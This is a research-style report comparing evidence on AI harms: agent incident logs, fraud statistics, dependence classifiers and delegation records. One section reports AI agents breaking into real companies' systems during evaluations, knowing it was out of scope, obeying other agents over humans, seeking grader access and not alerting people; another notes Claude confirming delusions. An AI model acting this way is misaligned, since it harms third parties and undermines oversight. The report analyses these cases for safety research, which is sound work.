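The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected cases from ordinary use for *Scheming in the Wild* (2026). Its researchers searched X for posts in which people shared their exchanges with chatbots and agents, and selected those that appeared to show a system deceiving its user or working against instructions. This method has an advantage over incident databases because it finds cases that never reach a newspaper. But it depends on users noticing the behaviour, finding it worth posting and reporting it honestly, and screenshots seldom include the system's full instructions. As with incident reports, a rise in such posts does not necessarily mean that the systems are behaving worse.

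Developers' own logs avoid some of these problems. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst ones. Logs also record the total number of runs, which makes it possible to calculate how often incidents occur. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three breaches, or about one in 47,000.

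AISI's rate was one run in 12. The gap between this and Anthropic's rate is little evidence of a difference between the models, because Mythos 5 appears in both sets. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted only successful access to real systems, and most of its runs may have given the agent no way to reach one. A useful rate would include only runs in which the agent could have overstepped.

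### Misconfiguration or disregard of limits?

Anthropic attributes its breaches to misconfiguration. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, likewise describes them as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is based on press coverage that relied on Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm the company's explanation.

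Misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach a real company's systems, but not what the agent did there. A tester's mistake may shift the blame, but the action was still unauthorised, because only a system's owner can permit someone to break into it. The dispute is about whether the agents had enough information to know that they should stop, and carried on anyway.

There is strong evidence that the Hugging Face agents knew they were acting without permission. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified bug. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents that had been on the message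 board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. No more than six considered alerting a human, and none did.

This undercuts an early report in which Fortune (2026) said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The same article included OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. Hugging Face's chief executive also saw no malice on OpenAI's part. Both judgements may be right, but an agent can override a limit without wanting to hurt anyone. METR examined 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, and 97 appeared to want information about the grader or access to it.

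Some of the agents' behaviour looks more like confusion about authority than disregard of it. One agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no power to authorise a break-in. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and one researcher suggested to METR that this training might be why the agents followed one another's requests.

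The agents did observe some limits. A few refused to take part. One asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). These agents were already engaged in a break-in, so their reluctance to send an email suggests that they applied their limits unevenly. For most of the agents, the prospect of a passing grade seems to have outweighed the limit on attacking third parties.

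OpenAI set the dates of METR's inquiry and could remove confidential material, though METR believes the removals did not affect its conclusions. The finding that agents recognised the attack as out of scope rests on automated scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. That bias would probably lead METR to understate the misconduct.

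OpenAI agrees with METR on the main point and describes the agents' actions as misaligned. When it reviewed the research model's training, it found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe system settings had become more common during one training run, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose, so this finding relies on OpenAI's own account, though OpenAI has little reason to invent evidence that it trained a model to cheat.

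OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that ordinary users face the same risk. It also means that a customer's weakly configured agent could be much more dangerous than the public product.

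There is less evidence on Anthropic's breaches. An agent told that its target is fictional has reason to think it is allowed to attack, so its behaviour matters most once the target begins to look real. Paganini reports that the three models behaved differently at that point, which suggests that open internet access was not the whole explanation. However, each breach involved a different organisation, and some models may have seen stronger evidence than others that the target was real.

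Some of AISI's prompts led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task. AISI says this "does not fully explain" the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI has not established when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the episode was part of a fictional test.

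AISI and OpenAI also disagree about what AISI had forbidden. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agent to avoid using the open internet in this way or to avoid social engineering. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports OpenAI's view that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. Both can be true if the prompt prohibited some uses of the internet and didn't mention others. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a stated rule, while Mythos 5's conduct towards the maintainer was more serious but broke a rule that had not been written down.

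The law firm Pinsent Masons notes suspicions that the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of new models, and developers do benefit when their products seem powerful. But the theory fits the Hugging Face case badly. The victim announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had come forward, and OpenAI then had to admit that it had missed warnings for weeks.

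## Crime records and victim surveys on AI-assisted fraud

Fraud is better recorded than unauthorised actions by agents, because many victims who lose money report it to a bank, the police or a consumer agency. Official statistics therefore cover far more cases than any incident database. But they don't reliably show whether AI was used, because a victim usually sees only a message, a voice or a website and has to guess how the offender produced it.

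### AI in complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The centre labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The report gives no AI figures for earlier years, so it doesn't show whether AI-related complaints or losses are rising.

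The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint contains a reference to AI, even if nobody has established that the offender used it. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but in most cases the label probably rests on what the victim wrote. Victims who were deceived by a chatbot's messages will not be counted if they think a person typed them, while those who complain about a fake "AI trading bot" probably will be, even if the bot was only a web page showing invented profits. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the main US consumer protection agency, mentions cases of this kind, against companies that made false claims about using AI to earn money.

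The table compares AI-related losses with all losses for six types of fraud. In business email compromise, the offender poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632M | $8,649M | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30M | $3,047M | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $19M | $2,135M | 0.9% |
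| Confidence and romance | $19M | $929M | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13M | $363M | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7M | $798M | 0.9% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses. The FBI describes offenders who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly and to fake celebrity endorsements. Complaints about fake AI investments may inflate this figure, but the FBI does not publish how many there are.

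The 1% figure for business email compromise is best read as the share of losses in which the victim had some reason to mention AI. It probably understates how often offenders use AI, because these frauds often depend on a well-written email, which a chatbot can produce without leaving any sign the recipient would notice.

The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud but overstates it. It says the gap between the $632 million linked to AI and the total of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap is equally consistent with most of those frauds having involved no AI, and the complaints cannot show how much of the remaining money was lost to frauds using AI that nobody noticed.

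Emergency scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million of the AI-related losses the FBI reports, less than 1% of the total. The FBI doesn't specify how many of the callers used a cloned voice.

The average loss in AI-related complaints was almost $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which is unusually costly, is about three times as common among AI-related complaints as among complaints generally. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $117,000 for the others. This smaller gap might arise because AI makes the fraud more lucrative, or because people who lose more tend to write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

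There is little sign that AI-related fraud affects older people disproportionately. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

The $893 million is only an approximate total for fraud. It includes small sums from other crimes, such as extortion and harassment. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also omits about 40% of the AI-related complaints, though these account for only about 11% of the money.

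### Asking victims directly

Most victims never complain to the FBI, but surveys can reach some of them. Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). It worked with the Stop Scams Alliance, and the study's funders included JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, which excluded most identity theft and theft of card details.

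About 6% of the adults said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, and they had lost $4,371 on average. Gallup multiplied these figures by the number of US adults:

5.8% × 267 million adults × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. It is based on roughly 300 victims, a few of whom lost far more than the rest, and those few losses can change the national total by billions. Across all the scams described to Gallup, including those that hit someone else in the respondent's household, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578.

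Respondents also told Gallup that 12% of the scams had included AI or a deepfake. Applying that share to the total gives AI-related losses of about $8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure.

This calculation assumes that scams involving AI cost as much on average as other scams, because the 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost. If they cost twice the overall average, as AI-related complaints to the FBI do, the total would be about $16 billion. If they cost half the average, it would be about $4 billion. The calculation also combines figures for different groups, since the $68 billion covers only scams against the respondents, whereas the 12% comes from 472 cases that include scams against other members of their households. Only about 57 of those cases involved AI.

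Gallup's figure for AI scams is about nine times the FBI's, the product of two factors of similar size. Gallup's total for all scams is 3.3 times the FBI's total for all complaints, and its AI share is 2.8 times the FBI's.

Under-reporting explains much of the difference in total losses. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more but only 3% of those under $125, so the official figures miss a smaller proportion of the money than of the cases. The FBI also counts losses to businesses and from crimes that Gallup excluded, so the totals don't cover exactly the same losses.

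AI's share probably differs between the two sources largely because Gallup asked every victim about AI, while a complainant to the FBI had to mention it. Being asked may remind people of a detail they would otherwise have left out, but it may also encourage them to guess. Gallup acknowledges that victims may find AI hard to detect. For example, 40% of the scams involved a website that collected financial or personal information, and a victim cannot tell whether the offender used AI to build it. The true share could be well above 12%, or below it if victims now suspect AI whenever a scam is convincing.

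beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. This is not independent evidence for an estimate of several billion dollars, because the federation started from the FBI's data. Its figure is about seven times the FBI's $893 million. Its estimates for cryptocurrency losses and for all losses are also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it applied the same multiplier throughout. The multiplier corrects for victims who did not report, assuming that victims report AI-related fraud as often as any other fraud. It does not correct for victims who reported a fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

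Uncertainty about total fraud matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI's share. The FTC's estimate of consumer losses for 2024, adjusted for under-reporting, was as high as $195.9 billion, almost three times Gallup's estimate for 2025.

### Why the trends disagree

Sources also disagree about whether fraud is rising. Losses reported to the FTC rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025 (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). But Javelin Strategy & Research, a company that surveys consumers about fraud every year, found that scam losses fell from $19.5 billion to $10.7 billion (*Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust*, 2026). In the UK, losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into making a bank transfer, rose by 19% (FStech, *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn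 despite reforms*).

| Measure | How cases are found | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud reported to the FTC | Complaints | $15.9B | Up 27% |
| Javelin's scam estimate | Online survey of 5,010 US adults | $10.7B | Down 45% |
| UK authorised push payment fraud | Records of banks and other payment firms | £576M | Up 19% |

The FTC attributes most of the rise in total reported losses since 2020 to a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The number of reports also grew from 2.6 million in 2024 to 3 million in 2025, though some of that growth could reflect victims' greater willingness to complain. The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

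Javelin's figure partly reflects a change in measurement. Sando (2026), in *2026 Identity Fraud Study*, writes that the company sharpens its questions for scam victims each year, and she lists clearer definitions of scams among the reasons for the fall. She also credits better public awareness and industry task forces. Javelin adds in its press release that more scams now take information instead of money, so any resulting theft may be counted in a later year or as identity fraud. Sando warns against treating the lower losses as lower risk.

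Javelin's survey may also miss the largest losses. Javelin and Gallup found similar numbers of victims (about 18 million and 15 million), but Gallup's average loss was more than seven times Javelin's $579. Part of the difference may be that Gallup left out people who lost no money. But Javelin's estimate of losses from all scams in the country is also lower than the losses reported to the FTC, and since many victims never report, the two can't cover the same frauds. The 45% fall in Javelin's survey is therefore weak evidence against a rise driven by very large losses.

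The conflict is clearest in investment fraud. The FBI recorded a 25% increase in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, but Javelin Strategy & Research reported a 41% fall in romance scams, in which it includes "pig butchering", where the offender befriends the victim for weeks or months before proposing a fake investment. Victims may call the same scheme a romance scam in one place and an investment fraud in another, so neither figure reliably measures how common such schemes are.

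In the UK, investment fraud losses rose 40% to £221.5 million, accounting for about two-thirds of the increase in authorised push payment losses. Over the same year, unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell 5%, so total payment fraud rose only 4%. These figures come from financial firms that belong to a trade body, and UK Finance (2026) notes that its cases count defrauded cards or accounts rather than people. The rise in authorised push payment losses appears to conflict with another finding. *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) describes an independent report that credits new reimbursement rules with lower losses. That report covers the rules' first year, which began in October 2024, while UK Finance compares calendar years.

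None of these three trends measures AI-assisted fraud, though headlines can suggest that they do. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* is about UK Finance's totals for all payment fraud. The article presents the fact that two-thirds of authorised push payment cases began online as a reflection of scammers using AI. But online fraud is much older than generative AI, and scammers can still post a fake advert for concert tickets without using AI.

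### AI present and AI to blame

Even a perfect record of every fraud that involved AI would not measure uplift, which in money terms is the loss that AI caused:

loss caused by AI = actual loss − loss that would have occurred without AI

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write to its targets and takes $1 million from them in a year. Without the chatbot, the gang would have written fewer and clumsier messages and taken $800,000, so AI caused $200,000 of the loss. If every victim mentions AI, official records will link it to the full $1 million, five times the loss it caused. If no victim notices the AI, the records will link none of the loss to it.

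The FBI's $893 million could be higher or lower than the losses that AI caused. It leaves out frauds in which victims didn't notice the AI, but it includes frauds that would have succeeded without AI and some that may have involved no AI. There is no good estimate of the size of either error.

The timing of the growth in fraud does not clearly point to AI. Total losses reported to the FBI grew by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. Losses have since grown by between 21% and 33% a year. In dollar terms, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest, at more than $4 billion each, so the figures do not rule out a substantial effect from AI. City AM reports that UK losses from authorised push payment fraud in 2025 were the highest since 2021, when they were slightly higher. Better bank defences could have hidden a contribution from AI in the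 years between.

Cryptocurrency is another possible explanation, because it lets victims send large sums abroad in payments that are hard to reverse. It was involved in 54% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025 and 74% of AI-related losses. If a fraudster uses a deepfake to advertise a fake cryptocurrency exchange, the complaint may be labelled as both AI-related and cryptocurrency-related, but it doesn't show whether the fraud would have succeeded without AI or without cryptocurrency.

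Single cases are sometimes better evidence than the totals that AI caused a fraud to succeed. The Arup employee was suspicious until the deepfake video call reassured him, so the fraud would probably have failed without the call. Few complaints show AI's effect this clearly. Experiments with scam conversations can measure that effect directly, because the researchers decide which targets talk to an AI.

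### What developers and Interpol can see

AI developers can sometimes detect the use of AI in fraud when victims cannot. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, based on what the users asked their models to do. In 2025, for example, OpenAI described an operation, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering high pay for trivial online tasks. The people who received those messages would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved, so any complaints they made would probably not have carried the FBI's AI label.

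An AI developer seldom learns about the victims of fraud committed with its models, because offenders move the conversation to a messaging app and take the money through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. It also can't see models that offenders run on their own computers, or misuse by accounts that its monitoring missed. The cases it publishes are therefore only a selection, and their number depends partly on how hard the company looked. They are good evidence of what offenders use AI for, but a very poor basis for estimating how much fraud results from it.

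Interpol, which coordinates police forces in different countries, is better placed to describe the organisations behind the fraud. According to Legis1, it warned in 2026 that financial fraud now sits "at the centre of polycriminality", meaning it overlaps with organised crime, human trafficking and cybercrime. Legis1 also gives an estimate of $442 billion for worldwide losses in 2025 to scams of all kinds, whether or not they used AI. Interpol depends largely on what national police forces know and share, and those forces don't learn about most of the victims who never report. Even when police learn from an arrest that an offender used AI, they don't learn how much he would have stolen without it.

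The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the conversations. These organisations could already talk to thousands of targets cheaply, which affects how much difference AI is likely to make. If they use AI to run the same frauds with fewer trafficked workers, victims' losses will not change and crime statistics will not show AI's effect. If they keep their workforce and use AI to reach more people or work in more languages, losses would rise, but the complaints would look much the same as before.

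## Usage records and surveys on dependence and delegation

People who become dependent on an AI system rarely report it, so there is no equivalent of the FBI's fraud complaints for this harm. But developers have records of conversations in which some users say they cannot get through the day without the chatbot. Developers also log how often people let an agent act without checking each step. These records cover far more people than any survey could, but a few companies hold nearly all of them and decide what to publish.

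### How a developer counts dependent users

A developer usually takes a sample of conversations, has a language model label each one against written definitions, and publishes only the totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built for this, which finds patterns across millions of conversations without anyone having to read them. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

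Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a procedure in which a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

This protects users' privacy but makes errors hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Three outside research groups that used the tool in 2026 first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's records do, so some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's records.

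Rare conditions are also hard to identify accurately, even when the question is clear. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 0.15% of whom are dependent on it, and a classifier (software that assigns labels) catches 90% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 1,350 users and wrongly flag 9,985.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
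| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, about 12%, are dependent. The classifier is right about 99% of all users, but so many users are not dependent that the 1% of them it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. A developer that published only the share flagged would report 1.1%, more than seven times the true share of dependent users.

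A developer that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In this example, (1.13% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives the correct share, 0.15%. But if the developer thinks the false positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate rises to 0.26%. Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough requires people to check a very large number of users. Even if they checked 10,000 users who were not dependent, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 0.15% the developer is trying to measure.

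### Emotional attachment to ChatGPT

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's definition is close to emotional dependence, since it separates healthy use from concerning patterns such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

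OpenAI acknowledges the problem of rare categories. It says that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It does not give the classifier's error rates. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the classifier must be much better than the one in the example, because it flags far fewer than 1% of users. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, though, about two-thirds of the users flagged would be false positives.

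OpenAI's separate estimate for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is also 0.15%, but the two groups only partly overlap.

Attachment may also be hard to recognise in a single message. OpenAI has worked on detecting risks that only become clear over time, but that work focuses on self-harm and harm to others, not on emotional reliance.

### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

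*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude for a message to send to a romantic interest, appeared to send it word for word, and came straight back for the next one.

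The team called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or what happened afterwards. They also rated conditions that might make such harm more likely. Two of these, reliance and attachment, correspond closely to user dependence. The table shows how many conversations the classifier rated moderate or severe, and their share of the whole sample.

| Category | What a moderate case looks like | Conversations | Share |
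|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | 7,200 | 0.48% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | 7,883 | 0.53% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | 13,172 | 0.88% |
| Reliance | The user has difficulty functioning without AI | 3,850 | 0.26% |
| Attachment | Claude takes the place of human relationships | 4,150 | 0.28% |
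| Vulnerability | The user is in acute distress or major upheaval | 31,222 | 2.1% |

Severe cases were rarer. The most common severe form of disempowerment potential, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

Some users in the reliance group asked whether they should shower or eat first, and some worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter of the group had no functioning support from other people. Users in the attachment group most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, though romantic relationships with it were also common.

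The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for around 40% of conversations, which lowers the overall rate. A companion app could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude even if its chatbot behaved no worse on any given topic.

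Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings with a person's. The two matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%. But the test used only 50 conversations, each rated in seven categories, and the team deliberately included many that looked severe. The results therefore give little information about how often the classifier wrongly flags an ordinary conversation.

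Before the main classifier ran, a smaller model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, which made false positives less of a problem. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. If the main classifier wrongly labelled 1% of these as reliance, about 1,100 of the 3,850 would be false positives. Without screening, the same error rate would have produced about 15,000. The true error rate may well be above 1%, though, because the conversations that pass screening are the ones most easily mistaken for dependence. Screening also loses real cases. In a separate test, it discarded 9% of the conversations that the main classifier would have rated moderate or severe for reliance, attachment or a similar condition.

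The team used one label to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also picked up the reverse. In the 539 conversations they analysed for this label, the second most common pattern was the user playing the master and making Claude act as the servant.

The 0.28% for attachment can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, because OpenAI counted people and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Suppose 999 people each have five conversations a week with a chatbot, and one dependent person has 50. That person is 0.1% of the users but accounts for about 1% of the conversations. The two companies also used different definitions, so the figures do not show that Claude's users are more attached than ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT has the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, OpenAI's 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

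The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave a rating to complain about them, so emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. The rise is therefore weak evidence that more users are becoming dependent.

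### A national survey and a service outage

Surveys can cover users of any chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people in the UK for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), using a sample designed to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and another 4% daily.

Of those who had used AI in this way, 58% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, so studies of companion apps alone would miss much of this use.

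AISI's 4% and OpenAI's 0.15% measure different things, so both could be right. AISI asked the public about a habit, while OpenAI looked among its own users for signs that the habit had become unhealthy. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of dependence, since someone who tells a chatbot about her day every evening may have plenty of friends and barely notice if the service closes.

AISI came closer to measuring dependence by studying outages of a companion service. It analysed a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. The forum has about 2.5 million members and normally received about 33 posts an hour. During one outage the rate was more than 30 times higher, and negative posts surged. Many posts made during outages described withdrawal symptoms, including anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some people wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting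 their responsibilities.

An outage is useful evidence because users do not choose when it happens. Someone who feels low after voluntarily giving up a chatbot may already have felt low before quitting, but a user's mood cannot cause an outage. Distress when a system is unavailable is also part of what emotional dependence means.

The forum posts are weak evidence of how common such distress is. Even at the peak there was only about one post an hour for every 2,500 members, and the most upset members were probably the most likely to post. Some of the surge must have come from people asking whether the service was down, which happens when any popular website fails. AISI does not report how many posts described withdrawal, or compare the outage with one at another service, such as an online game. Without that comparison, it is hard to distinguish dependence on a companion from annoyance at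 losing a favourite pastime.

### Cause and harm

None of these sources can establish that using a chatbot made anyone dependent or unwell. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and talk of AI consciousness.

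Heavy chatbot use may make people lonely or unwell, but people who already feel that way may also turn to chatbots more often. Surveys and usage records cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true of the same person. Randomised trials can, if they assign people to different amounts or kinds of use.

Conversation records show the order in which things were said. In most of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found distorted beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Users typically asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and they built further claims on the answer. This makes it plausible that Claude contributed, but a person with a developing delusion might have become more convinced over the same hours without a chatbot, and the records offer no comparison with similar people who didn't use one.

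Harm is just as difficult to observe, because it usually happens after the conversation ends. The team searched for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them or regretted doing so. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted in ways inconsistent with their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or lost money after Claude supported their conspiracy theories.

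Sharma and colleagues consider these percentages a lower bound, since a user who regrets a message may never return to say so. They may be right, but false positives could offset some of the missed cases. The 0.018% amounts to about 270 conversations, drawn from the 13,172 in which users had handed over significant decisions. If the software wrongly found signs of harm in 1% of those 13,172, about 130 of the 270 would be errors. The team had only a handful of real examples to check the software against.

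A developer that relied on user ratings to find harm would miss people who were still deceived. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were well below average where users had made moral judgements or taken actions that did not fit their own values, and those users had often expressed regret.

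### How much people delegate to agents

Logs of AI agents show more about delegation, because they record what the agent did and whether the user approved it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other developers had built on its models.

Claude Code's longest periods of uninterrupted work, roughly the longest one in 1,000, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because these are extreme cases, they do not show how long an ordinary user leaves the agent alone. The increase was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this to mean that better models are not the only reason for the increase, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

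According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work well when a task goes wrong slowly, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second.

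Users may also trust an agent more because it has become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reports both figures only for its own staff, who probably know the agent's weaknesses unusually well, so other users may not have the same success with so little supervision.

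Approval rates are limited evidence of how closely users supervise agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company suggests that manual review can become a habit, and uses the figure to support a mode that does not need it. But most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Judging supervision requires knowing how many harmful requests users approved, which the approval rate does not show.

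The new default also makes later figures harder to interpret. A session may run in auto mode because Anthropic chose that setting rather than because the user trusts the agent.

Extensive delegation may reflect expertise rather than over-reliance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An expert who can describe a task precisely and recognise a bad result may have good reason to delegate more than a beginner.

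In a pilot programme that gave outside groups access to Anthropic's tool, Stanford University researchers found that over half of the Claude conversations they studied involved delegating a consequential task. They counted a task as consequential if it affects other people or is hard to undo, a definition broad enough to include a routine email to a colleague. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users generally adapted what Claude produced instead of copying it.

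Users who change an answer have not necessarily checked it, and chat records often don't show whether they did. A lawyer's transcript, for example, may be the same whether or not the lawyer looked up the cases that Claude cited. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* lists 24 behaviours that make for safe and effective use of AI, but the company could observe only 11 of them in its records, because the other 13, such as considering the consequences of sharing AI-generated work, take place elsewhere.

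### What agents have the power to do

The potential damage from delegation depends heavily on whether the agent's actions can be undone. Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many sessions. If an agent takes 200 actions per session and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being irreversible, about 18% of sessions will include at least one irreversible action.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. He divided them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

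Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of downloads, so the figures mainly reflect use by programmers.

Stein measured use by download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the programs that supply these tools. He could not see whether anyone who downloaded a tool used it. The sample also covers only public tools, so a bank's internal agent would not appear in it. The 65% is therefore better evidence of what developers want their agents to be able to do than of what agents do each day.

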